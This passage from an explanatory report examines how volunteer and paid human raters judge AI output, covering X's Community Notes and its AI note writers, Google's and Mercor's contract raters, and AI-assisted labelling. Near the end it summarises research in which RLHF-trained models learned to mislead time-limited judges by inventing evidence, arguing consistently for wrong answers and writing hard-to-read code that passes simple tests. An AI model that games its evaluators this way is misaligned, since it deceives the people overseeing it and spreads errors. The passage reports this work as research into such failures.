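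Learning otherwise might discourage visitors who vote out of goodwill, but it gives those who come for free answers no reason to leave. They are more likely to leave when another free chatbot offers equally good answers and they don't have to read two responses to each question.

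## Community Notes: volunteer raters who judge and train AI writers

Community Notes is a fact-checking programme that the social network X, formerly Twitter, started in 2021. Volunteers write and rate notes, which are short, sourced texts that correct a misleading post or add context to it. If raters approve a note, X shows it under the post. Volunteers also rate AI-written notes, but unlike Arena's visitors, they mostly didn't ask for the text they judge and get no free chatbot in return. By March 2026 about 1.4 million people had joined, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Meta and TikTok have copied the idea, but only X publishes the ratings, as de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld point out in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (2025).

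Until September 2025, people wrote nearly all Community Notes. A year later, AI accounts run by X were writing more than half of the notes X showed, while people still did all the rating. Community Notes is therefore probably the largest current example of volunteers giving feedback on AI output, and X also uses their ratings to train the AI.

### How X decides which notes to show

Newcomers can only rate notes. Once they have rated enough notes accurately, they can also propose a note on any post. Other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as poor sources. A scoring program then shows the note, rejects it or leaves it waiting for more ratings. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by X's Community Notes team, puts the practical minimum at about ten ratings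 for showing a note and five for rejecting it.

Most notes get no verdict. By June 2026, X had shown 9.4 per cent of the notes written since January 2024, while 87.1 per cent were still waiting for a verdict, according to a later update of the analysis in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). Some of the waiting notes have few ratings, and others have plenty but are supported mainly by one side of politics.

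In the pilot, X showed the notes with the most helpful ratings. This favoured partisans, who tended to approve notes by people on their own side, as Mohammadi (2026) explains. X replaced the count with a rule that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core:

rating = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note)

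A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the program searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. The first term, μ, is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and i(user) is how generous a particular rater is. The two f terms place people and notes on a scale that the program derives from past ratings. In practice, the scale runs from the political left to the political right. The remaining term, i(note), is the approval that neither generosity nor politics explains. This is the note's score, and X shows notes that score above 0.4.

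Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, so that i(user) is 0, and f(user) is −1 for people on the left and +1 for people on the right. Two notes each get eight helpful votes out of ten:

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 say helpful | 0 of 2 say helpful | 0.2 |
| Note B | 4 of 5 say helpful | 4 of 5 say helpful | 0.5 |

For note A, the formula has to give 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so 0.3 + i(note) − f(note) = 1 and 0.3 + i(note) + f(note) = 0. Adding the two equations gives i(note) = 0.2. For note B, both sides average 0.8, so the ratings don't differ by politics, f(note) is 0 and i(note) is 0.5. X would show only note B.

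The real program also pulls every score towards zero. This affects notes with few ratings most, so they score lower, as *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains. If the pull were as strong as four extra ratings, note B, with its 10 ratings, would score 0.5 × 10/14, or 0.36, and stay hidden. With 20 ratings in the same proportions, it would score 0.5 × 20/24, or 0.42, and X would show it.

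Unlike the Bradley–Terry formula, this rule can discount a crowd's political lean, but it treats an accurate note that one side dislikes the same way it treats note A. In 2026, right-wing influencers claimed that the vote count for mayor of Los Angeles was rigged against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and people and AI writers proposed notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that none of the notes won enough agreement. De la Fuente and her co-authors found that roughly half of the notes X showed were about "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle.

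The notes that do pass are usually accurate. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a check in which medical professionals judged 97 per cent of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. So the rule seems better at blocking inaccurate notes than at approving accurate ones.

### Letting AI write, and training it on the ratings

Some contributors had automated their work before X invited AI writers. The most prolific was a security firm that used software to flag phishing links, according to Indicator, a publication that follows the programme. In July 2025 X announced that developers could build AI writers too. BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* quotes X as saying that they "must earn the ability to write notes", and reports its assurance that they would help people rather than replace them. By the autumn an AI account had the most notes shown, according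 to Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*. X had shown 174 of its 1,143 notes (15 per cent), compared with 105 of 443 (24 per cent) for the most successful person. The AI account led because it wrote more notes.

Li and colleagues, who included members of X's team, proposed that only people should rate notes and that AI writers should learn from those ratings, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. Developers would train a reward model to predict how different kinds of contributors would rate a note, then combine the predicted ratings into an expected i(note) to use as the reward. An AI trained this way would learn to write notes that both sides accept, whereas ordinary preference training would teach it to please whichever side supplied more raters.

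They also warned that if people sometimes find a false note helpful, the training will reward persuasive falsehoods, and a better model will be better at producing them. The AI might also settle on one bland, inoffensive style, so they suggested extra rewards for notes that try something new. And they worried that people would lose interest in writing notes, and perhaps in rating them, while the number of AI notes overwhelmed the remaining raters.

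X has since put part of the proposal into practice. Community Writer, the software behind X's own AI accounts, uses a version of the company's Grok model that X trained further on Community Notes data, including what people had found helpful. Miller and colleagues describe this training only in general terms, so it is unclear how closely it follows the 2025 proposal.

### Saving raters' attention

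The design paper treats raters' time as scarce. A new AI writer must first pass three automatic checks on its latest 50 notes. At least 95 per cent must have working links, and at least 98 per cent must pass a filter for abuse. The third check uses a model trained on past ratings to predict whether people will find a note helpful. At least 30 per cent of the notes must score above the weakest fifth of notes that X has shown, and no more than 30 per cent may score as low as the weakest twentieth. These thresholds are low. Of 65 accounts that started the process, 32 later published notes for rating and 19 were still active in June 2026.

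The quota after admission is stricter. It depends on a writer's hit rate, which is the number of its notes shown minus the number rejected, divided by all its recent notes. (One version of the calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so as not to punish writers for choosing obscure posts.) If X shows 14 of 100 notes and rejects 2, the hit rate is 12 per cent and the writer may submit 110 notes a day:

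| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 12% | 110 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Most people would do badly under this system. Among notes written by humans that had a verdict or at least ten ratings, X showed 10.4 per cent and rejected 9.0 per cent. The hit rate, which is the share shown minus the share rejected, was 1.4 per cent.

X also limits AI writers to lists of posts that users have questioned. The shortest list has about 430 posts a day, each with note requests from several people. The longest has about 24,400 a day, and one person asking Grok whether a post is true can be enough to put it there. Only writers with a good record get the longer lists.

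The Community Writer adds its own filters. One model predicts which posts could get an approved note and drops most posts from the longest list. Two models then write drafts, and further models reject drafts that look unhelpful, repeat a recent mistake or cite a source that doesn't match the picture in the post. In June 2026 the system drafted about 240,000 notes. AI models rejected about five in six before any volunteer saw them, and the system submitted the remaining 40,000 or so, of which X showed about 3,600.

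Once a note is open for rating, another model checks the votes every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail. It usually waits for five ratings but can act after three if it is very confident. This saves work, but a few early raters can get a note deleted that might have won wider agreement later. Miller and colleagues found that the model's predictions improve as ratings accumulate, so its earliest deletions are based on the weakest evidence.

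Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown, but used 22 per cent of the ratings. It needed about a quarter as many ratings per shown note as all other writers combined.

### What written suggestions add

An AI writer can learn from ratings whether a note worked, but not how to fix it. In February 2026, X launched Collaborative Notes, in which Grok writes a draft and contributors can suggest changes as well as rate it. X said, "You can watch it get better in real time," in a post quoted in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*.

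*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers every collaborative note up to 5 May, with 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. Only about one in twenty of the 211,850 pieces of feedback was a written suggestion. An AI model sorted these suggestions by purpose, after agreeing well with two human annotators on a sample. The most common purpose was to challenge a claim, at 40 per cent. A further 21 per cent concerned the programme's rules, mainly whether the post needed a note, and 5 per cent objected to the use of AI.

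Grok adopted 38 per cent of the suggestions that criticised a source and 31 per cent of those about wording, but only 1 per cent of those that expressed a moral or personal opinion. It adopted specific suggestions more often than vague ones. This pattern is reasonable, although it means that Grok determines which human feedback is used.

The last version of a note scored higher on average than the first, and notes with more revisions improved more. De and colleagues conclude that human feedback makes notes more helpful. That is plausible, but part of the improvement may be chance. The system is more likely to replace poorly rated notes, and a note that scored unusually badly the first time would tend to score better the next time even without important changes. The notes that started lowest did improve most, which De and colleagues attribute to their having more room to improve. To separate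 the effect of feedback from chance, X could have Grok revise some drafts without seeing the suggestions.

Among 285 revisions that used at least one suggestion, scores rose about 0.09 more for those that incorporated a challenge to a claim than for the others. Suggestions from frequent raters were associated with larger gains, and suggestions from people with extreme political positions were associated with smaller ones.

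X showed the public only 1.8 per cent of these notes, compared with 14.1 per cent of ordinary AI notes and 9.0 per cent of human notes from the same months. One reason is a shortage of raters, with a median of 5 per collaborative note against 12 and 23 for the other two kinds. Only 41 per cent of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. Ratings do not carry over between versions, so each revision uses up rater attention that the quotas and filters are meant to save. De and colleagues suggest carrying earlier ratings forward. Still, 76.5 per cent of the posts had no other kind of note, so some of the notes X showed were on posts that would otherwise have had none.

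### Are the AI notes better?

The R Street Institute compared all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. The averages in the fourth row follow from its totals:

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Shown | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Shown, as a share of those with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Average ratings per note | 55 | 81 |
| Ratings per shown note | 304 | 908 |

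R Street describes AI notes as three times more efficient, but that figure combines two differences. X showed AI notes twice as often, which is a real gain in efficiency if the notes are comparable. AI notes also attracted about a third fewer ratings each, which could just mean that they arrived late or that fewer people saw the posts.

The AI and human notes are not very comparable, because AI writers get posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post. AI writers also have to label a post as misleading, whereas 17.6 per cent of the human notes argued that a post was fine. X doesn't publish notes of that kind, and without them the human rate would be at most 8.9/0.824, or 10.8 per cent. That is still well below 18.0 per cent, but the quota also limits how much a poor AI writer can publish, and no equally strict limit applies to the human notes.

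Li and Bakker avoided the problem of AI and human writers choosing different posts by comparing their notes on the same ones. They ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes. X showed 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones, the reverse of R Street's result. This time the AI was at a disadvantage because it had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. When a post had both kinds of note, the human note came first 66 per cent of the time. The median AI note got 22 ratings and the median human note 51, and the scoring rule marks down notes with few ratings.

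To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. After they allowed for differences between posts, the AI notes' advantage was 0.019, which is statistically significant but small compared with the threshold of 0.4. The share of notes that would have been shown did not differ reliably between the AI and human notes.

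Individual ratings favoured the AI notes more clearly, but the advantage depended on the rater's politics. It was about 0.10 for a rater at the centre of the political scale. Li and Bakker estimate that it would be about the same for a rater at −0.5 on the left, but only 0.01 for one at +0.5 on the right. Raters liked the AI notes' neutral language and better sources. The journalism magazine CJR found AI notes neither obviously better nor worse than human ones, with large differences between AI writers. The evidence suggests that people like a good AI writer's notes slightly more than the average human note, but not that those notes are twice as good.

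The AI's success rate also seems to have fallen as it wrote more. DiResta and Indicator's editors report in *Briefing* (2026) that X's own accounts now get about 9 per cent of their notes shown, counting deleted ones. That rate is similar to those of other leading AI writers and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers.

### More notes, and fewer from people

AI writers took over the visible notes within months:

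| Period | Share of shown notes |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 11%, all AI writers |
| First weeks of January 2026 | about 18%, all AI writers |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3%, eight AI accounts |
| June 2026 | 52%, X's Community Writer |
| September 2026 | 55%, six accounts run by X |

The first two figures come from Indicator's *Grok is this true*, and the figure for May comes from a later Indicator article. At that point, Indicator believed that the eight accounts were anonymous bots and that power was passing to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, after X's team published its design paper, DiResta reported that X itself ran the accounts behind most of the AI notes. In her view, the programme had taken decisions about misinformation away from the company but had since given much of that power back.

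X responds that people still decide which notes it shows. Keith Coleman, who oversees the programme, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on display proves that people value them. Miller and colleagues add that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and has the same quotas as other developers' writers. These points are fair, but control over what raters see also gives X power, because raters who reject X's notes still can't approve a note that nobody proposed. X also has advantages over outside developers despite the shared rules. Its accounts use Grok and search X's posts for free, while outsiders pay, and its terms forbid developers to train foundation models on X's content, though X trains its own models on it.

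X has a good case that AI writers have increased coverage. It says that the number of notes shown per day rose by 86 per cent between the start of September 2025 and 20 September 2026. In June, 42 per cent of posts with a shown note had only AI notes, 30 per cent had only human notes, and the rest had both. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note on the AI-only posts and were satisfied with it. That is probably true of some people, but others may have given up on writing a note because a bot had already written one. The AI notes add coverage only on the remaining posts, where no person would have written a note anyway.

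Combining X's figures with DiResta's makes it possible to test whether AI writers have crowded out human ones. For every 100 notes that X showed before AI writers arrived, it showed about 186 a year later, and its own accounts wrote about 102 of those. The other 84 came from people and other AI writers, so the number of notes shown that were written by people fell by at least 16 per cent, even though the total rose sharply.

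AI writers may not have caused that fall. The number of people writing notes was already declining in 2025, and by R Street's count people then wrote a steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month until March 2026. R Street concluded that AI wasn't displacing people, but that conclusion covers only the period before X's accounts took over, when AI wrote at most an eighth of each month's notes. Grok may also have drawn people away, since anyone can now ask it about a post without waiting for a note.

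### Do the volunteers stay?

Note writers are leaving sooner. Of those who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023, 46 per cent were still writing a year later, compared with 31 per cent of those who started in the second half of 2024. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues point out that newcomers used to make up for these losses because X kept opening the programme to more countries, but X now has no countries left to add.

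Authors may give up because X shows so few of their notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested this by comparing newcomers whose first note scored just above 0.4, the threshold for publication, with those whose first note scored just below it. Notes this close to the threshold should be about equally good, so any difference in behaviour would come from seeing the note in public. Publication raised the chance of a second note by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 24, which leaves the question open. Indicator reported in October 2025 that the first version of the analysis had found a reliable effect of 5 per cent. During an outage in May 2025, when X showed no notes at all, the number of contributors fell to 57 per cent of its usual level. Many people evidently kept contributing without any visible result, at least for a short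 time.

There is less evidence on raters, but it is less worrying. De la Fuente and her co-authors found that the monthly numbers of ratings and raters had been roughly flat for the two years to October 2025. They called this stagnation and blamed weak incentives. Nobody seems to have published the same series for the year since, although X's data would allow it. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues put the number of people active in a month, including those who only rate, at about 605,000, compared with about 40,000 who write.

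In October 2025 Indicator feared that AI writers, which can add notes but not rate them, would lengthen the queue of notes waiting for ratings. A year later DiResta found that 88 per cent of notes were waiting, a share that had hardly changed in three years. X's quotas and filters may partly explain why the share held steady, but the queue still grew because there were more notes.

### Which part of the work is difficult?

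The monthly figures imply about 14 people who only rate for each person who writes. This is a ratio of people, like the one from Stack Exchange, and far above two to one. It would match the idea behind that ratio only if rating were routine and writing difficult. That was roughly true when people had to research every note themselves, but AI has made first drafts easy to produce.

R Street assumes that rating a note takes a minute and a half, which is enough time to read the post and the note but hardly enough to check the sources. Checking them properly can take as long as writing the note did. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wack, Warren and Alam, which found that people are less likely to rate notes on claims that take more effort to research and refute. Because raters choose which notes to rate, easy notes get plenty of ratings and hard ones too few, even with hundreds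 of thousands of raters. This also weakens R Street's estimate that more ratings would let X show another 6,193 AI notes. R Street assumes that neglected notes would succeed as often as the others, but raters may have skipped many of them because they were hard to judge or not worth showing.

X's filters could make the imbalance worse. They remove notes that they predict raters won't approve, so an accurate note on a divisive subject may never reach a rater. X then collects ratings mostly on AI notes that its models already predicted raters would approve, and a model learns less from these than from its mistakes.

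People still have to do some of the hard work. In half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, the rater's reason was that the post didn't need a note, compared with 42 per cent for human notes. Some of the AI notes had corrected a joke as if it were a serious claim. A rater doesn't need to do any research to notice this, but does need to understand what the post was for. AI writers also struggle with new rumours, because somebody with knowledge of the events has to explain them first. DiResta, who runs an AI writer for election rumours, found that many official websites block bots, so hers often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker has published the answer.

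Miller and colleagues hope that their filters will also help to keep volunteers, because rating a note that later appears in public is satisfying, but they offer no measurements. Snapshot Serengeti's volunteers left sooner without the empty photographs. However, a bad note gives raters less of a rest than an empty photograph does, because they have to read it, so X may be right. X could test this by randomly varying how many weak notes each rater sees.

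A more serious risk is that people who lose interest in Community Notes because AI does the writing will stop rating too. According to R Street, the right to write notes is the only meaningful reward that X offers for rating. That right is worth less when a bot has usually written the note already. The keenest raters also tend to be writers. Of the people who rated collaborative notes, 83 per cent had earned the right to write their own.

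## Paid raters: anonymity, time limits and the transfer of routine judgements to AI

Contributors to Community Notes choose which notes to rate, whereas most commercial raters are paid to judge whatever the software assigns them, and many work against a timer. Commercial raters' judgements shape the most popular chatbots, so developers can use a lesson from volunteer communities only if it still holds under these conditions.

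### Crowds, contractors and expert marketplaces

AI developers buy much of their human feedback from other companies. These include crowd platforms, outsourcing firms that hire raters by the hour and assign them to a client's products, and expert marketplaces that recruit doctors, lawyers and engineers for particular projects.

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor, one of these marketplaces, in 2023 as a recruitment site for engineers. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been clients. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. Google doesn't disclose how many people rate its AI products, but The Nation (2025) gives an estimate of up to 12,000 across seven to ten contractors. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI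 Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, quotes a social media post that puts the number of OpenAI's raters at about 10,000.

The marketplaces grew because simple ratings were no longer enough. Chatbots trained on them had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test code by running it. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers now pay professionals to write detailed lists of what a good answer must contain, which serve as the test.

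The Chinese feature follows a writer it calls Katya, who had lost her work in content marketing to ChatGPT. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people invented requests that a user might make, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Her next project was more routine. She graded a chatbot's real conversations on whether it had followed instructions and used a suitable tone. Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

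Pay varies enormously. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, based on a survey of 160 American data workers, reports a median of $15 an hour. A job listing, Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering that rate to civil rights attorneys. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which covers 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026, shows how much the platform matters within a single field:

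| Field | Lowest median rate on any platform | Highest median rate on any platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

Some of this gap exists because the platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. A high advertised rate also doesn't guarantee many hours. In its listing, Mercor expects 10 to 20 hours a week and warns that projects may end early.

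### The raters of Google's AI products

More is known about Google's raters than about most others, because many of them have talked to reporters. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces in full a Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former raters at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. GlobalLogic hired 25 "super raters" for Google's AI in 2023 and later had almost 2,000, mostly in the United States. Generalist raters started at $16 an hour and super raters at $21.

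One worker typically compared answers, chose the one that fitted the guidelines better and marked any violations. She also had to check whether the answers were true and cited accurate sources. Because raters apply a written standard instead of their own taste, the preferences they record are largely Google's. The guidelines changed so quickly that raters found it hard to apply them consistently.

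One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15 within six months of starting, for answers of about 500 words and sometimes more. Another, Rachael Sawyer, had to complete dozens of tasks a day at 10 minutes each. Some raters of Bard, the forerunner of Google's Gemini chatbot, had as little as three minutes, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, two 500-word answers take four minutes to read. That leaves 11 minutes of a 15-minute task for checking facts, or six minutes of a 10-minute one. This may be enough time to check a restaurant recommendation, but it is hardly enough for a medical answer.

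Raters also worked outside their expertise. GlobalLogic's guidelines had told them to skip prompts they lacked the critical expertise to rate. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the rule changed in December 2024, and raters had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful material that required a consent form. One contractor objected that skipping had improved accuracy by passing the task to somebody better suited. A super rater told Bansal that he got several questions a day he wasn't qualified to handle, including recent ones on astrophysics and mathematics. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer, had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer and imagined a newly diagnosed patient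 reading them.

Google replied that raters comment on style and format as well as content, and that it asks them to judge only what they understand. That defence is reasonable if the form has a separate question for each quality, since a person who knows no astrophysics can still say that an answer is badly laid out. It fails if raters must also say which answer is better overall, because they will tend to choose the better-looking one, and the note about expertise helps only if somebody acts on it.

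Google also says that the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". But a measurement can influence which version of a model a company releases, so bad ratings can still do harm. The workers' accounts are also hard to reconcile with Google's statement. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* repeats an allegation from Wired that the raters' work trains Google's AI. Outsiders can't determine whether it does without access to Google's systems.

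GlobalLogic gave the same case to more than one rater and held a meeting when they disagreed. One worker said that the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the answer. Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told Bansal that such meetings can improve accuracy but that confident or highly motivated people may sway the result. When raters agree only because of pressure, the benefit of asking two people is lost.

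The ten workers who spoke to a newspaper are not a random sample, and unhappy workers were probably more willing to talk. The Communications Workers of America survey has a similar bias, since the union ran it with the advocacy group TechEquity, but its findings agree with the ten workers' accounts. Of the workers surveyed, 87 per cent said they regularly got tasks for which they had too little training, and more than half of those with an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the work accurately.

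### What pay rewards and whom it keeps

Time limits undo much of the care that an hourly wage should encourage. On Planet Hunters, workers paid by the minute took longer and were more accurate than those paid per item. But a rater on $16 an hour who must finish each task in 10 minutes earns about $2.67 per task, and falls behind a quota if a difficult one takes 20 minutes. Slow, careful workers then risk losing their jobs, rather than part of their pay as they would under a piece rate.

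When Jackson-Artis joined GlobalLogic, her managers told her that quality mattered more than quantity. Within days they asked why she had spent an hour on one task, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Managers can count finished tasks immediately, but checking whether a judgement was right takes another person's time.

Unpaid waiting also lowers workers' hourly earnings. About two-thirds of those in the union survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent got paid for this time. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour, or $435 a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting would reduce the effective rate to about $13.60 an hour, and eight would reduce it to about $11.80.

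People who accept these terms often need the money. A quarter of the surveyed workers relied on public assistance. The better-paid work attracts a different group, which Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and new graduates with advanced degrees. Many of them are well qualified, but a shortage of other work doesn't reliably select for good judgement. In the Quizz experiment, unpaid visitors who didn't know the answers tended to leave, while paid workers tended to stay. GlobalLogic banned skipping, so its workers couldn't decline even a single task.

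Companies also let raters go regardless of the quality of their work. Mercor's client paused Katya's first project after she had worked on it for two days and cancelled it a few days later. More than 200 contractors on Google's AI products told reporters that they had lost their jobs without warning in August 2025, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). They alleged that the dismissals were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. When raters are let go, the operator loses whatever they had learned about the guidelines. Stack Exchange also lost experienced people, but rarely because it removed them.

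### Anonymous to the public, known to the employer

Commercial raters, unlike answerers on Stack Exchange, do not build a public record under a name of their choice. Nobody outside the project can see their good judgements, and they seldom find out what happened to them. A GlobalLogic worker told Bansal that she and her colleagues had no idea where their ratings went or what they were for. Katya's managers referred to the company whose AI she was training only as "the client".

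Employers, however, know a great deal about their raters. Mercor used an AI system to interview Katya about her CV, ran a background check on her and required monitoring software on her computer. Unlike Arena's visitors, who are unsupervised and unknown to everyone, Mercor's contractors are unknown only to the public, so all the pressure on them to do well comes from their supervisors. That can work if the supervisors can recognise good judgement, but they often have little to judge by except speed and agreement with other raters.

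Secrecy makes it easier for raters to hand their work to a chatbot, because no reader or asker will ever see the result. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has dismissed multiple contractors, out of thousands, for doing this. Internal rules quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) ban ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors. The ban on detectors may be meant to stop contractors from pasting confidential text into outside websites.

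The dismissals include only people who were caught, so they are weak evidence of how many cheat. A contractor who writes an answer with ChatGPT may leave recognisable phrases in it, but one who asks ChatGPT which of two answers is better and clicks on that one leaves no trace except perhaps an unusually quick decision. Cheating is therefore hardest to detect in preference comparisons. Pay and timers presumably increase the temptation, but they don't fully explain it, since unpaid volunteers also submitted ChatGPT's text to OpenAssistant.

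### Judging an answer in three minutes

Time limits cause a different problem, which gets worse with more training. A model trained on people's approval may learn to produce answers that hurried people will approve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people judge answers that a model wrote before and after such training, without telling them which were which.

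In the reading task, 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They could write their own tests and run the code, and earned up to $9 for a confident, correct decision.

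The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using one reward model that imitated people who had judged similar arguments and another that learned from Chatbot Arena's votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot had shown that people typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

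| Task and source of the reward | Time allowed | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 3 min | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 3 min | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 10 min | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both times. Training raised people's approval of the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the answers more accurate. A developer who looked only at approval would have thought the models were improving. In the first row, people ended up wrong more often than they would have been by chance.

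The results came from changes in the answers, not from careless raters. People used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540). The trained reading model was better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong choice, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so people relied on their own few tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

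Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same time limit before and after training, so the limit alone can't account for the increase. They had no group without a limit. The problem also didn't depend on hurried judgements in the training data, because the people whose judgements trained the first reading reward model had no time limit. The limit probably made the errors hard to catch. The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words, which take 15 minutes to read, so people with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The answer key came from people who had as long as they wanted.

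These rates are out of date, because the models were small ones from 2023 and the raters had to judge only whether an answer was right. Google's raters, who get 10 or 15 minutes for two answers of about 500 words, also have an easier job than people given three minutes for a long passage. The choice of what to reward still matters. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were correct, the models improved and misled people far less. The professionals who spend hours writing criteria on Mercor supply something closer to that kind of reward, although a list of criteria can also leave out the mistake that matters.

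### Sending the easy comparisons to AI

Price is the main reason to replace raters with AI. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a preference from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that AI preferences contain little random error but a lot of bias. Bias doesn't average out as random error does, so buying more AI labels doesn't reduce it.

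A mixture looks attractive, with AI judging the easy comparisons and people the hard ones. The developer then has to find the hard ones without asking a person about each. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do it in four steps:

1. An AI model labels every comparison, following a description of what the users want.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels.
3. The reward model scores both answers in each pair, and the developer subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen one's. A large positive difference means that the label fits the general pattern, and a low or negative one means that it doesn't.
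4. People label comparisons from the doubtful region. The developer adds these to the labels that seem safe, trains a new reward model and repeats the process.

Three pairs show how this works. The probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula, and the differences are invented:

| Difference in score | Chance the reward model gives to the AI's choice | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
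| 3.0 | 95% | Kept |
| 0.1 | 52% | A person decides |
| −2.5 | 8% | Reversed without asking anyone |

The third case is defensible because a label that strongly contradicts the pattern in all the others is more likely to be a slip. The actual cut-off points depend on where the curve of differences bends sharply.

Xu and colleagues tested this method on two public datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. The method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with only 6 to 7 per cent of the human labels. Models trained on the mixed labels did better than models trained on human labels alone, perhaps because the process removes some of the raters' random mistakes.

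The method finds labels that are inconsistent with the rest, so it can miss a bias that runs through all of them. If the AI judge always favours long answers, the reward model will too, and those pairs will be classed as safe. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues have people check fewer than one in a thousand comparisons from the safe region, or fewer than 100 out of 100,000. This check can expose a major misunderstanding, as intended, but if one safe label in a hundred is wrong, it will probably find at most one mistake and leave over 900 undetected.

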